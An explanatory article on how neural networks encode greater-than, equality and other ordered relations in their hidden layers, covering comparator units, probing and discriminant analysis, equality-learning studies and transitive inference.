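# How neural networks encode greater-than, less-than and other ordered relations in their hidden layers

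## Ordered relations and hidden layers

An artificial neural network turns one list of numbers into another through layers of simple calculations, and a training procedure adjusts the settings of those calculations until the outputs are correct. Many of the tasks given to these networks require putting two items in order, such as deciding which number is larger, which event came first, or which side of a balance goes down. A network that does this correctly must represent the order of the two items somewhere between input and output, usually in its hidden layers, which are the layers between the input and output layers. Researchers have looked for these representations since the early 1990s, at first in networks with a handful of hidden units and recently in large language models.

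### Relations and orders

A relation is a condition that a pair of items either meets or fails. "Is taller than" is an ordinal relation. It depends on order, and if Ann is taller than Ben, Ben cannot be taller than Ann. "Has the same blood group as" is a categorical relation, which depends on membership or sameness and implies no order.

An ordinal relation is a total order if it puts all the items it applies to in a single sequence. The relation must be transitive (if *a* beats *b* and *b* beats *c*, then *a* beats *c*) and asymmetric (if *a* beats *b*, then *b* does not beat *a*), and any two distinct items must be comparable. The finishing order of a race without dead heats is a total order. "Is an ancestor of" is not, because neither of two cousins is an ancestor of the other. Rock, paper, scissors has a winner for every pair but is not transitive, because rock beats scissors and scissors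 beats paper, but rock loses to paper. For any pair of ordinary numbers, exactly one of greater, less and equal holds.

A total order on a finite set takes little storage, because one number per item is enough to determine how any two items compare. For the digits from 1 to 9, nine numbers can replace a table of answers for all 72 ordered pairs of unequal digits. The numbers need not be evenly spaced. The values 1, 2, 3 and the values 1, 10, 11 put three items in the same order, so a network can stretch or squeeze its internal scale considerably and still answer every comparison correctly.

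### Hidden layers as spaces

The basic part of a network is the unit. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) defines a unit as a weighted sum of inputs plus a constant called the bias, followed by a nonlinear function that turns the sum into the unit's activation. In the textbook's worked example, the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and the bias is 0.5, so the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 give 0.10 + 0.18 + 0.09 + 0.50 = 0.87. A common nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero (ReLU(*z*) = max(*z*, 0)). An older choice is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1 and would turn 0.87 into 0.70.

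The weighted sum and the bias cancel along a flat boundary in the input space, which is a line if the unit has two inputs, a plane if it has three, and a hyperplane in general. The weights set the boundary's tilt, and the bias shifts it. A ReLU unit's output is positive on one side of the boundary and zero on the other.

A hidden layer is a set of such units in parallel. Each input to the network corresponds to a point in hidden space, which has one axis per unit, and the units' activations are the point's coordinates. A region is a connected part of hidden space whose points share a meaning or lead to the same output. A direction is a fixed weighting of the hidden units. A point's projection on that direction is a single number, the sum of its activations after each is multiplied by its unit's weight.

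The textbook's example of what a hidden layer can do is exclusive or (XOR), a function that outputs 1 when two binary inputs differ and 0 when they match. In the terms above, this is the categorical relation "different". Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit cannot compute XOR, because no straight line has (0,1) and (1,0) on one side and (0,0) and (1,1) on the other. Two hidden ReLU units solve the problem. One computes ReLU(x1 + x2) and the other ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1). Together they map both (0,1) and (1,0) to the hidden point (1,0), while (0,0) maps to (0,0) and (1,1) maps to (2,1). The first activation minus twice the second is then 1 for the inputs that differ and 0 for those that match. Mapping (0,1) and (1,0) to the same point makes XOR easy to compute from the hidden layer, but the hidden layer no longer records which input was 1.

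### A comparator with two hidden units

The same kind of layer can compare two numbers, *a* and *b*. Its two hidden units are h1 = ReLU(*a* − *b*) and h2 = ReLU(*b* − *a*). The weights on *a* and *b* are 1 and −1 for h1 and −1 and 1 for h2, and both biases are zero.

| Input (*a*, *b*) | h1 | h2 | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 2) | 3 | 0 | greater |
| (9, 6) | 3 | 0 | greater |
| (2, 5) | 0 | 3 | less |
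| (4, 4) | 0 | 0 | equal |

Every "greater" pair falls on the h1 axis, every "less" pair on the h2 axis, and every equal pair on the origin. Both h1 and h2 are comparator units, meaning that their activity depends on which of the two items is larger. They are active on opposite sides of the line *a* = *b*. Without h2, "less" and "equal" would both produce zero, and later layers could not distinguish them.

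Two directions in this small space encode relations between the numbers. The difference h1 − h2 always equals *a* − *b*, so its sign gives the ordinal relation. The sum h1 + h2 equals the distance between the numbers, which is zero only when they are equal, so the same two units also encode the categorical relation "different". A bias would move the boundary. For example, ReLU(*a* − *b* − 2) is active only when *a* exceeds *b* by more than 2.

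The inputs (5,2), (9,6) and (103,100) all produce the hidden point (3,0), so the layer keeps the relation and the size of the gap but loses the sizes of the two numbers. This is a relation code, in which activations represent how two items compare. A different layer, with h1 = ReLU(*a*) and h2 = ReLU(*b*), copies positive inputs, so (5,2) stays (5,2). This is a magnitude code, in which activations represent how large one item is or where it ranks, and no unit depends on which item is larger.

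People easily confuse the two codes, partly because the same probe can succeed on both. A probe is a simple model that a researcher fits to activations to test what can be decoded from them. A linear probe for "greater than" would succeed on the copying layer as well as on the comparator, since the line h1 = h2 separates the cases perfectly. Its success on the copying layer would show only that both sizes are available there, and the network may compare them later or never. Conversely, if all the inputs are digits from 1 to 9, a probe for the size of *a* will do better than chance on the comparator layer, where it ought to fail, because a gap of 8 can only come from 9 and 1.

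### Comparison without a hidden layer

Some networks need fewer hidden units than the two-unit comparator. In *A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Robust Generalization*, Shultz, Nobandegani and Wang (2023) trained small networks with cascade-correlation, an algorithm that starts with only input and output units and adds hidden units one at a time if the task requires them. The networks learned to compare the integers 1 to 9 without adding any hidden units.

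Each network received the two numbers as plain quantities, so for 2 and 3 the left input unit was set to 2 and the right one to 3. It had two sigmoid output units, with a target of 1 for the unit on the side of the larger number and 0 for the other. Including a bias for each output, there were six weights to learn. Twenty networks, starting from different random weights, mastered the 72 pairs in an average of 9.65 passes through the set.

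*A Neural Model of Number Comparison with Surprisingly Robust Generalization* (Shultz, Nobandegani and Wang, 2022), an earlier version of the same group's work, shows algebraically why such a simple network suffices. The statement *a* > *b* is equivalent to β(*a* − *b*) > 0 for any positive β. An output unit with weights β and −β therefore computes the comparison in its weighted sum, and the exact value of β hardly matters. The two number weights entering each output should then add up to about zero, and across the twenty networks they nearly did. In one representative network, the left output had weights of 1.4 and −1.22, and the right output had weights of 0.97 and −1. Because the network has no hidden layer, the comparison can be read directly from its parameters, which is rarely so simple in larger networks.

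The networks also handled numbers far outside their training. Mean accuracy was 97% on two-digit pairs, 96% on three-digit pairs and 93% on four-digit pairs, with twenty random pairs in each test. It was 90% on negative integers and 99.9% on decimals such as 1.5 and 9.5. Approximate subtraction alone accounts for these results. Shultz and colleagues credit the network with learning the basics of the Arabic number system, which seems too generous because a thousand enters the network as an activity of 1000, without digits or place value.

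These weights also explain the network's errors. Ignoring biases, when the representative network compares 8 and 9, the left output receives 1.4 × 8 − 1.22 × 9 = 0.22 and the right output receives 0.97 × 9 − 8 = 0.73, so the network correctly picks the right side. With 1000 and 1001, the sums are about 179 on the left and −29 on the right, so it wrongly picks the smaller number. The weights almost cancel, which is accurate enough for single digits, but the remainder grows with the numbers until it outweighs a small difference between them. Negative numbers may cause a related problem, since a bias that offsets the remainder for positive inputs adds to it for negative ones.

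Moyer and Landauer reported in 1967 that Stanford students choosing the larger of two digits were slower, and made slightly more errors, when the digits were close in value. Psychologists call this the distance effect and take it as evidence against a memorized table of answers. The networks of Shultz and colleagues also show the effect because their output is graded. A small *a* − *b* leaves the sigmoid outputs near the middle of their range, so a decision stage that accumulates the outputs step by step needs more steps to reach its threshold. Shultz and colleagues also report a ratio effect, with worse performance on 8 and 9 than on 2 and 3. Much of this is probably the distance effect again, because their networks respond almost entirely to differences, and difference and ratio correlate at −0.84 across the digit pairs.

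### When size has to be learned

The problem is so easy for these networks because their input already encodes magnitude. An activity of 9 is larger than an activity of 2 before any training, so the network only has to learn which sign each weight needs. Other input schemes build in the order more explicitly. In thermometer coding, which several models of number comparison use, the number 6 switches on units 1 to 6. Shultz and colleagues object that no biological system would come with the right number of units for an endless range of numbers.

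Suppose instead that each digit has its own input unit on each side, so that a 7 on the left activates only the "left 7" unit. This input doesn't encode that 7 is greater than 3. A network can still compare the digits without a hidden layer if it learns a value r(*n*) for each digit *n*, with weight r(*n*) from the digit's left unit and −r(*n*) from its right unit. The output then receives r(*a*) − r(*b*), and the nine values serve as ranks learned from comparisons. However, the network no longer generalizes to 12, which has no unit and therefore no rank.

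Pictures are harder still, because the network must first identify what each one shows. At the 2025 meeting of the Cognitive Science Society, Strock, Liu and colleagues presented such a network in *Symbolic numerical generalization through representational alignment*. It takes two images, each showing either one to nine dots or a handwritten digit, and chooses whether the left or the right one shows the larger number. They trained it first on pairs of dot images, then on pairs of a dot image and a digit. After this training, but before any on pairs of digits, it chose the larger of two digits 82% of the time, against a chance level of 50%.

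In another version, the middle stage taught names instead of comparisons. The network learned to attach the same nine labels to dots and numerals, with some dot comparison mixed in to prevent forgetting. It reached 88% on its training task but only 59% on comparing numerals. Labels are categories, so a network can label every 7 correctly without any activation that represents 7 as greater than 6.

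To see what the training had changed, Strock and colleagues showed the network single images and averaged a late layer's responses to each number. They then reduced the averages to three dimensions and rotated the result until one axis followed numerical size as closely as possible. This measures the magnitude code, since the network makes no comparison. Choosing the best-fitting axis makes some order likely to appear, so the correlation between the positions of the numerals and those of the dots is more informative. It rose from 0.25 to 0.94 after training with mixed comparisons but reached only 0.47 after training with labels.

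After further training on numerals alone, the sizes were still in order, with the correlation holding at 0.96, but accuracy at comparing dot pairs fell from above 94% to around 75%. Strock and colleagues attribute the drop to a drift between the two scales, whose average separation grew from 0.12 to 0.28 over the same stage. Their evidence for this explanation is correlational, but the result shows that a magnitude code can stay ordered while the answers that depend on it get worse.

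### Inside a transformer

Language models also receive symbols whose size they have to learn. Nearly all language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words, numbers or pieces of them) and give each token a learned vector. Each vector then passes through a stack of blocks, or layers, often 12 to 96 of them (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). A block contains attention heads, which bring in information from other token positions, and a feedforward network, usually called the MLP, which treats each position separately. The MLP has one hidden layer, whose units are the MLP neurons. Heads and MLPs add their results to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream, which later layers read. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat the stream as a communication channel that does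 no processing itself.

Two numbers in a sentence start at different token positions, so before an MLP can compare them, an attention head has to move information about one to a position that has information about the other. Suppose the residual stream at that position then holds *a* along one direction and *b* along an orthogonal direction. An MLP neuron that weights the *a* direction by 1 and the *b* direction by −1 has the activation ReLU(*a* − *b*), which is half of the hand-built comparator. Any neuron in the layer could play this role. The two directions are harder to locate than the neuron because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the whole residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. A single coordinate of the stream therefore need not mean anything, so researchers look for directions that encode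 magnitude.

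## Regions of hidden space that stand for categories and relations

In a trained network, inputs that call for the same output often end up near one another in hidden space, so around 1990 several researchers began to treat hidden layers as maps, with each region standing for a class of inputs. A later layer can respond to a class if a boundary separates that class's region from the others. The hyperplanes of ReLU units also divide a space into regions, but these need not correspond to any class. Distinct regions are enough for a categorical relation, but an ordinal relation also depends on how the regions are arranged, because regions for "small", "medium" and "large" can be distinct without being in that order.

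### Finding regions in activations

Cluster analysis takes the activations for every input and repeatedly merges the two closest points or groups until only one group remains. The merges form a tree. In 1989, Jeffrey Elman applied this method to a network he had trained on simple sentences. Wiles (1993) reports in *Representation of Variables and Their Values in Neural Networks* that the hidden patterns for "dragon" lay close together, near those for "monster" and "lion". These clusters belonged to larger groups for animals, animate things and nouns, and the widest split separated nouns from verbs. The input vectors did not encode these categories, so the network must have learned them from which words follow which.

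A cluster tree cannot show order, because either branch of every split can go on the left. A tree of ten words has 2⁹ = 512 equally valid left-to-right orders.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the points vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. It uses no labels, so it can miss a distinction that matters for the output but accounts for little of the variance.

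Canonical discriminant analysis (CDA) uses labels that the analyst supplies. It looks for the direction **w** that maximizes

J(**w**) = (**w**ᵀB**w**) / (**w**ᵀW**w**),

where B is the covariance of the group means and W is the covariance of the points around their own group's mean. The ratio is the variance between groups divided by the variance within groups, after projection on **w**. Later components maximize the same ratio while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and *g* groups allow at most *g* − 1 components.

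Suppose two groups have four points each. In both groups the first hidden unit is 0 or 1. The second unit is 0.35 or 0.45 in one group and 0.55 or 0.65 in the other, and each combination of values occurs once within a group. The first unit has 20 times the variance of the second (0.25 against 0.0125), so PCA picks it, even though it doesn't distinguish the groups. CDA picks the second unit because its ratio of between-group to within-group variance is 4 (0.01 to 0.0025), while the first unit's ratio is 0.

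### Intersecting regions

Some early studies treated each region as one state of a finite state machine, which is always in exactly one of a fixed list of states. Every state then needs its own region, and the number of states multiplies with each new feature. Wiles and Ollila argued in *Intersecting regions* (1992) that a hidden layer can avoid this by letting regions overlap.

Wiles and Ollila's first example was a network that Wiles had trained with Anthony Bloesch on sequences from three logical functions (XOR, AND and OR). The equivalent machine has six states, one for each combination of function and output. When plotted on two canonical components, the hidden patterns formed three vertical bands for the functions and two horizontal bands for the outputs. The six states lay where the bands crossed. Five overlapping regions are only slightly fewer than six separate ones, so Wiles and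 Ollila moved to a task with more combinations.

The new task used simple visual scenes with two locations. Each location was either empty or held one object, which had one of three shapes and one of three colors. A location therefore had 3 × 3 + 1 = 10 possible contents, which gave 10² = 100 scenes. The network was an encoder, which had to reproduce its input at its output. It had 12 input units (three for shape and three for color at each location), 20 hidden units and 12 output units. Wiles and Ollila trained it on all 100 scenes, so the study examined how the network represented scenes and did not test generalization.

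They then ran CDA on the hidden patterns, with one group for each of the ten possible combinations of zero, one or two colors. The groups formed ten clusters inside four overlapping regions, one for each color and one for scenes with an empty place. The pattern for a scene with a red object and a blue one lay where the red and blue regions overlapped. When they labeled the patterns by shape instead, CDA found four more overlapping regions along other directions in the same space. A hidden point could thus belong to the regions for red, blue, triangle and square at once.

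A scene with a red triangle and a blue square falls into the same four regions as one with a red square and a blue triangle, so those regions alone are not enough to determine which object is red. To reproduce both scenes, the network must distinguish them by also encoding which color goes with which location.

Overlapping regions save space when the task grows. If the scenes also had a blue or a green background, a finite state machine would need 200 states instead of 100, but the hidden layer would need only two more regions. Wiles and Ollila suggest the network could create them by dividing the space along an unused dimension.

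To the researchers' surprise, scenes with zero, one and two objects occupied separate regions of hidden space, although computing the outputs did not require the number of objects. They attributed this to spare capacity and trained a second network with only 8 hidden units, in which these regions were no longer separate.

Counting dimensions supports their explanation. The number of objects is the sum of the six shape inputs, so it lies along one direction of the input space. The 100 input vectors span ten dimensions, five for each location, because a location has as many active shape units as color units. Twenty hidden units can copy all ten dimensions. Eight units must lose some information even before their nonlinearity, a mild case of the crowding that occurs when quantities share a small layer. Losing the number of objects does little harm to the outputs when none of them needs it.

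Wiles and Ollila report only that the regions for zero, one and two objects were separate. They do not report whether the regions followed numerical order, with the one-object region between the other two.

### Three variables in six hidden units

After the work with three colors and three shapes, Wiles studied variables with more values. She started with the *n*-2-*n* encoder, in which each of *n* values has its own input unit and the hidden layer has just two units. Leonid Kruglyak had proved in 1990 that suitable weights exist for any *n*, and Raymond Lister had found in 1992 that an 8-2-8 encoder arranges its eight hidden patterns around an octagon. But training time seemed to grow exponentially with *n*.

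Wiles and her colleagues found that using a block code for the outputs instead removed most of this difficulty. In this code, each value turns on a consecutive run of half the output units, wrapping around from the last unit to the first where necessary. Training time then grew roughly in proportion to *n*.

She combined three such variables, each with 14 values, in a network with 42 input units, 6 hidden units and 42 output units. There were 14³ = 2,744 input patterns. A typical network brought every output within 0.4 of its target after 24 passes through the set and within 0.2 after 178, but another 500 passes did not bring them all within 0.1.

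In one trained network that Wiles analyzed in detail, hidden units 2 and 4 represented the first variable, units 3 and 5 the second, and units 1 and 6 the third. The architecture did not assign units to variables, but training split the 42-6-42 problem into three 14-2-14 problems.

The octagon comes from the 8-2-8 encoder, but the block code implies a similar ring for each pair of hidden units here. Each output unit must be on for seven consecutive values and off for the other seven, so a straight line must separate the two groups in the plane of the two hidden units. Values seven steps apart have opposite targets on all 14 outputs, so they must lie on opposite sides of every line. These conditions put the 14 values in cyclic order around the plane. Since the inputs had no neighbors, the ring is due in large part to the output code that Wiles chose. She acknowledges this, writing that block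 codes embody a similarity structure.

### Lines, rings and what one hyperplane can separate

A ring suits categories because a single hyperplane can separate any one value on it from the rest. If *n* values are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 and projected onto the direction that points at one of them, that value has a projection of 1, its two neighbors have cos(360°/*n*), and all the others have less. A threshold just below 1 therefore isolates the chosen value. The margin for error shrinks quickly as *n* grows, because the neighbors' projections rise from 0.71 for 8 values to 0.90 for 14 and 0.998 for 100.

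On a line, a hyperplane is a single cut point. It can separate lower values from higher ones at any place, such as those above 5 from the rest, but it cannot isolate a value in the middle. For example, no unit with weight *w* and bias *b* can have an input that is positive at 0 but negative at −1 and 1. This would require *b* to be positive while *w* + *b* and −*w* + *b* are both negative, but those two sums add up to 2*b*, so *b* would also have to be negative.

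At the other extreme, *n* values can sit at the corners of a simplex, the generalization of a triangle or tetrahedron, where a single hyperplane can separate any subset from the rest. The table gives the number of these subsets for eight values, excluding the empty and full sets.

| Arrangement | Dimensions | Sets that one hyperplane can cut off | Number of sets for 8 values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 1 | the lowest few or the highest few | 14 |
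| Ring | 2 | any run of neighbors | 56 |
| Simplex | 7 | any set | 254 |

Whether a network needs a ring depends on its output layer. Wiles's outputs were sigmoid units, each with one hyperplane. A softmax output layer computes one score per class, exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum to get probabilities, so the class with the highest score is the most probable. For a position *x* on the line, let the scores for classes −1, 0 and 1 be −2*x*, 1 and 2*x*. At *x* = 0 the scores are 0, 1 and 0, so class 0 is the most probable. At *x* = 1 they are −2, 1 and 2, so class 1 is. Class 0 is the most probable wherever *x* is between −0.5 and 0.5.

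Without the bias of 1, all three scores would tie at zero. In general, if each value *c* gets a score of *cx* − *c*²/2, the value nearest to *x* scores highest. A network with a softmax output can therefore name every value correctly from an ordered line, so correct naming does not show that its code is categorical.

A ring has the opposite limitation. A line can separate the numbers above any *k* from the rest, but no single direction ranks all the numbers. Suppose the numbers 1 to 8 lie in order around an octagon. The line that separates 5 to 8 from 1 to 4 has a different tilt from the line that separates 3 to 8 from 1 and 2. Projections onto any single direction rise along half the ring and fall along the other half, so 8 always lands near 1. If the numbers lie along a straight line instead, the same direction works for every *k* and only the threshold changes.

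### Evidence that regions are ordered

To test whether the regions are ordered along a line, an analyst can fit a separate probe for each cut, such as "above 3" and "above 6". If the regions are ordered this way, the probes should have nearly the same direction and differ mainly in their biases.

In another test, the analyst fits a direction to the activations for 1, 2, 3, 7, 8 and 9, then checks whether 4, 5 and 6 fall between 3 and 7 in the right order. Leaving values out matters because a fitted direction is weak evidence on its own. A 20-dimensional hidden space will normally contain a direction that puts ten group means in any chosen order, even a random one. The network may not use even a direction that passes this test, and the analyst can find out only by changing the activations.

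CDA has the same weakness, since it searches for whatever separates the groups it is given. If an analyst divides 100 hidden patterns into two groups at random, the difference between the groups will on average account for 20/99, or about 20%, of the variance along the best direction through 20 hidden units. With 8 hidden units, the share is 8/99, or about 8%. With ten random groups and 20 hidden units, the first component is the best of nine directions, and group differences account for an even larger share of the variance along it.

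A shuffled-label control measures this effect. The analyst randomly reassigns the same labels to the patterns, reruns the whole analysis, and repeats this many times. If the real ratio clearly exceeds the shuffled ones, it counts as evidence that the regions are distinct. To test their order, the analyst keeps the groups intact and shuffles only their ranks. With three groups, this second test can never be convincing, because a third of all arrangements put the right group in the middle.

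Wiles and Ollila report no shuffled-label control. Their comparison between 20 and 8 hidden units especially needs one, because regions can separate by chance more easily in the larger network. Chance is still unlikely to produce fully disjoint regions, given that 18 scenes have one object and 81 have two.

### Same and different

The difference *a* − *b* is negative for "less", zero for "equal" and positive for "greater". Because "equal" lies between the other two, a single hyperplane can separate "greater" from the rest but cannot isolate "equal". The two-unit comparator of the previous section can isolate it, since its activations add up to zero only when the numbers are equal.

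The same two units can compare binary vectors. Weights of 4, 2 and 1 on the bits turn the vectors 101 and 011 into 5 and 3, which the units compare as before. So there is a small network that detects equality, at least for short vectors, but training may not find it.

Gary Marcus raised this problem in 2001. He showed that a network trained on even binary numbers learned equality for those numbers but failed on odd ones. Even numbers end in 0 in binary, so the input unit for the last bit was never active in training.

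Weyde and Kopparti (2018), in *Feed-Forward Neural Networks Need Inductive Bias to Learn Equality Relations*, found that standard feed-forward networks did not reliably learn to tell whether two vectors are equal. They trained networks with ten hidden ReLU units on three quarters of a set of pairs of random binary vectors and tested them on the rest. Accuracy ranged from 37% to 75% depending on vector length, where chance was 50%. When they added one unit per bit next to the hidden layer to compute the absolute difference |*x* − *y*|, accuracy was 100% at every length. *Weight Priors for Learning Identity Relations* (2020) recast this structure as a prior on the weights of an ordinary network, which favors such a solution without special units.

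A follow-up paper, *Factors for the Generalisation of Identity Relations by Neural Networks* (Kopparti and Weyde, 2019), tested variations of the ordinary network. Wider hidden layers made no difference. Using five hidden layers instead of one raised accuracy from 55% to 61%, and sigmoid units or inputs of −1 and 1 raised it to 58%. The abstract gives 61% as the highest accuracy, but the text reports up to 68% for ten-bit vectors when 95% of the data went into training.

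These experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, because the tests of depth, width and type of unit used three-bit vectors. Only eight equal pairs of that length exist, so each network trained on six equal and six unequal pairs and was tested on four. The results for long vectors are based on more data but are unstable. An ordinary network scored 75% on 100-bit vectors in the earlier study and 50% in the later one.

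Weyde and Kopparti also tested an ordinal relation: whether one three-bit vector was at least as large as another when both were read as binary numbers. The ordinary network reached 75% accuracy, compared with 55% for equality at the same length. Always answering yes on the ordinal task would be right for 56% of all pairs. The gap between the two tasks fits the geometry, since a single hyperplane solves the ordinal task, with weights of 4, 2 and 1 on one vector and −4, −2 and −1 on the other. The absolute-difference units raised the ordinal score to 100% too, which is harder to explain because an absolute difference is the same whichever number is larger.

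### The reply from Geiger and colleagues

Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, attributed networks' failures on new objects and properties to how the inputs are coded. Backpropagation, the standard training method, does not change the weights from an input unit that is always zero in training. If that unit becomes active in a test, its weights are still random, so its effect on the answer is too. A code with one input unit per object has this problem with every new object, and a code with one unit per property has it with every new property.

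They instead represented each object as a vector of random real numbers, so that every input unit was active for every object. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units received two 10-dimensional vectors and had to classify them as same or different. No object in the test had appeared in training. Accuracy rose above chance almost at once and became nearly perfect after more than 1,000 examples. Learning was faster when the vectors had first been trained on unrelated yes-or-no properties. These results are averages over 20 runs using the best of many training settings, so they are better evidence that the networks can succeed than of how often they do.

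The argument about inactive input units explains Marcus's results with even and odd numbers well, but not the failures Weyde and Kopparti found on longer vectors, because random bits activate every input unit many times. Accuracy stayed at 50% to 52% although they included every test vector in the training set as part of an unequal pair.

Geiger and colleagues also give an analytic solution that repeats the two-unit comparator for each dimension. For vectors **a** and **b**, the hidden activations add up to the total absolute difference Σ|*aᵢ* − *bᵢ*|, and the network outputs "same" if this total is below a threshold. For the vectors (3, 1) and (2, 5), the total is 1 + 4 = 5.

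This solution can be made arbitrarily accurate, but they prove that no such network is perfect on real numbers. The network's output scores are continuous functions of the input, so if "same" scores higher than "different" at some pair (*x*, *x*), it also scores higher at (*x*, *x* + *ε*) for a small enough *ε*, even though those two numbers differ. The proof doesn't apply to binary vectors, because unequal ones differ by at least 1 and a threshold of 0.5 separates them exactly from equal ones. It doesn't apply to "greater than" either. If *a* exceeds *b*, it still does after a small enough change, so a single unit can have the right sign for every unequal pair.

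### How far the hidden layer changes

A newer explanation concerns the training process. In *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, Tong and Pehlevan (2025) varied how much a network's hidden activations change during training. In the "rich" regime, the activations change a lot and adapt to the task. In the "lazy" regime, they stay close to their random starting point, and the network learns mostly by reweighting features it already has.

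Their hand-built solution has four hidden units. Two have parallel weights for the two input vectors and compute ReLU(*s* + *t*) and ReLU(−*s* − *t*), where *s* and *t* are the sums of each vector's entries. The other two are comparators, with antiparallel weights, and compute ReLU(*s* − *t*) and ReLU(*t* − *s*). The output is the sum of the parallel pair minus *ρ* times the sum of the comparators. When the vectors are the same, both comparators are zero and the output is positive. When they differ, the output is negative with probability (2/π) arctan *ρ*, which is 50% for *ρ* = 1 and about 94% for *ρ* = 10. Which comparator is active depends on which vector has the larger sum, but adding the two discards that order.

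Rich networks developed parallel and antiparallel weights on their own. According to an approximate formula that closely matched the simulations, such a network should reach about 97% accuracy on new vectors after training on pairs drawn from only five vectors, regardless of their dimension. Lazy networks developed no clear structure of this kind, and the number of training vectors they need may grow with the square of the dimension.

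Tong and Pehlevan also used images that contained two blocks of random black-and-white cells. Rich networks could tell whether the blocks matched even when neither pattern had appeared in training, so binary patterns alone do not prevent networks from generalizing. The regime might explain why Weyde and Kopparti's networks failed, but Tong and Pehlevan did not rerun that experiment. But the richest network did worst at judging whether two photographs showed the same kind of object.

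Training on similarity can produce something close to a magnitude code. Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *A Relational Inductive Bias for Dimensional Abstraction in Neural Networks*, trained a network to judge how similar two shapes were when they varied in size and brightness. The network had to base its answer on the distance between the two shapes' positions in hidden space, and it developed separate, perpendicular axes for size and brightness. A standard network on the same task arranged the shapes along a curved surface. However, reversing an axis leaves distances unchanged, so the task did not determine which end of the size axis stood for "large".

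### Signals for same, more and less

In *A theory of the detection and learning of structured representations of similarity*, Doumas, Hamer and colleagues (2017) wanted signals for "same", "different", "more" and "less" that would be identical for any pair of objects and any property, such as height or width. They added a mechanism for this to DORA, a model of how people learn relational concepts.

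In the mechanism, two units stand for the two objects and inhibit each other. If one object is larger, its unit becomes active first, and the other unit becomes active only after the first stops. If the objects are equal, both units remain active together. Further units respond to these patterns, so that early activity alone signals "more", late activity alone signals "less", and joint activity signals "same". "Different" has no pattern of its own, although a network could derive it from either "more" or "less".

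Doumas and colleagues tested DORA on 100 random pairs of simple shapes. A separate network had already extracted each shape's absolute size, width, height and color from its image, and each shape also had ten irrelevant features. Over 1,000 learning trials, DORA learned roles such as "more in height" and "less in height" and linked them into the relation "taller". In all ten tests, it matched objects by their role in such a relation even when their other features favored the opposite match.

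Doumas and colleagues assume that a larger magnitude activates more neurons, just as a larger object covers more of the retina. This difference determines which unit wins, so the mechanism does not have to learn which magnitudes are larger. The assumption is reasonable for size, but it fails for digits that each have their own input unit.

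## Ranks learned from pairwise comparisons

When items have no magnitude of their own, a network has to learn their order from examples, but it may not need an example of every pair. In transitive inference, a learner sees only neighboring pairs from a hidden order (A is less than B, B is less than C, and so on) and must then compare items it has never seen together, such as B and D. A list of *n* items has *n* − 1 neighboring pairs and (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)/2 others, so a list of 20 items has 19 pairs to learn from and 171 to infer.

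With only three items, the test is too easy. A is always the smaller item in training and C always the larger, so a learner can compare A with C without considering B. Bryant and Trabasso avoided this problem by using five rods of different lengths, according to *Comparative Cognition Research Demonstrates the Similarity between Humans and Other Animals*. With five items, one untrained pair, B and D, contains neither end of the list. Training results don't separate B from D, since each is larger than one neighbor and smaller than the other. Longer lists have more such pairs, but in a list of seven, 9 of the 15 untrained pairs still include an end.

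### One score per item

As with the learned ranks r(*n*) for digits, a network can pass the test by learning one score s(*i*) for each item *i* and answering that *j* is greater than *i* whenever s(*j*) − s(*i*) is positive. Training on neighbors makes each neighboring difference positive, and these differences add up:

s(D) − s(A) = [s(B) − s(A)] + [s(C) − s(B)] + [s(D) − s(C)].

The total must also be positive, so the network compares A and D correctly without having seen them together. It is more confident about this pair than about neighbors, because the margin between A and D is larger than any of the three margins that add up to it. This is the distance effect again, known in research on transitive inference as the symbolic distance effect. *Transfer of a Serial Representation between Two Distinct Tasks by Rhesus Macaques* reports the same effect. After one session, the monkeys were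 almost perfect on pairs as far apart as A and G but still made many errors on neighbors.

The sum guarantees the effect only when one pair lies within the other. If A, B, C and D have scores of 0, 1, 1.4 and 3, the margin between A and C is 1.4, smaller than the 1.6 between the neighbors C and D.

A simple model can learn scores of this kind. *Transitive reasoning as linear classification* (2026) describes a linear classifier that assumes nothing about order or transitivity. Applying it to single items yields an ordered set of ranks, which is why it generalizes to new pairs and shows the distance effect.

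If a network instead memorizes each pair as a unit, learning about A and B doesn't help it compare A and D, so it can only guess on untrained pairs and shows no distance effect. But it can handle loops such as rock, paper, scissors, which scores cannot represent because no three numbers satisfy s(A) < s(B) < s(C) < s(A).

### When standard networks generalize

A trained network could learn a score for each item, memorize the pairs, or do both. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024), in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, analyzed which of these strategies standard learning methods produce. The simplest case is an additive hidden layer, whose activity is the sum of one part that depends on the first item and another that depends on the second. A linear readout of this layer can only add one number for each item, and training on both orders of each pair makes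 this sum a difference between the two items' scores.

Most hidden layers also respond to particular combinations of items. Lippl and colleagues found that a single number, the conjunctivity factor *α*, determines how this affects transitive inference. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, define it as

*α* = 1 − 2(K₁ − K₀) / (K₂ − K₀),

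where K₂ is the similarity between the hidden layer's responses to two identical pairs, K₁ the similarity for pairs that share one item in the same position, and K₀ the similarity for pairs that share none. If K₂ is 1 and K₀ is 0, an additive layer has K₁ = 0.5 and *α* = 0. A layer that treats every pair as unique has K₁ = 0 and *α* = 1. For a wide layer of ReLU units with random weights, *α* is about 0.15.

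Cheng and Lippl's formula applies to networks whose hidden layer stays fixed while the readout is trained. On an untrained pair, the output is exactly the difference between the two items' scores. On a trained pair, the network adds a correction specific to that pair. For any *α* below 1, the scores are in the right order because training favors small weights, and an item's score helps fit every pair containing that item, while a correction helps fit only one.

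Networks in the rich regime, whose hidden layers change during training, are less predictable. Lippl and colleagues found that these networks generalized poorly on transitive inference, although the same regime helped Tong and Pehlevan's networks judge equality.

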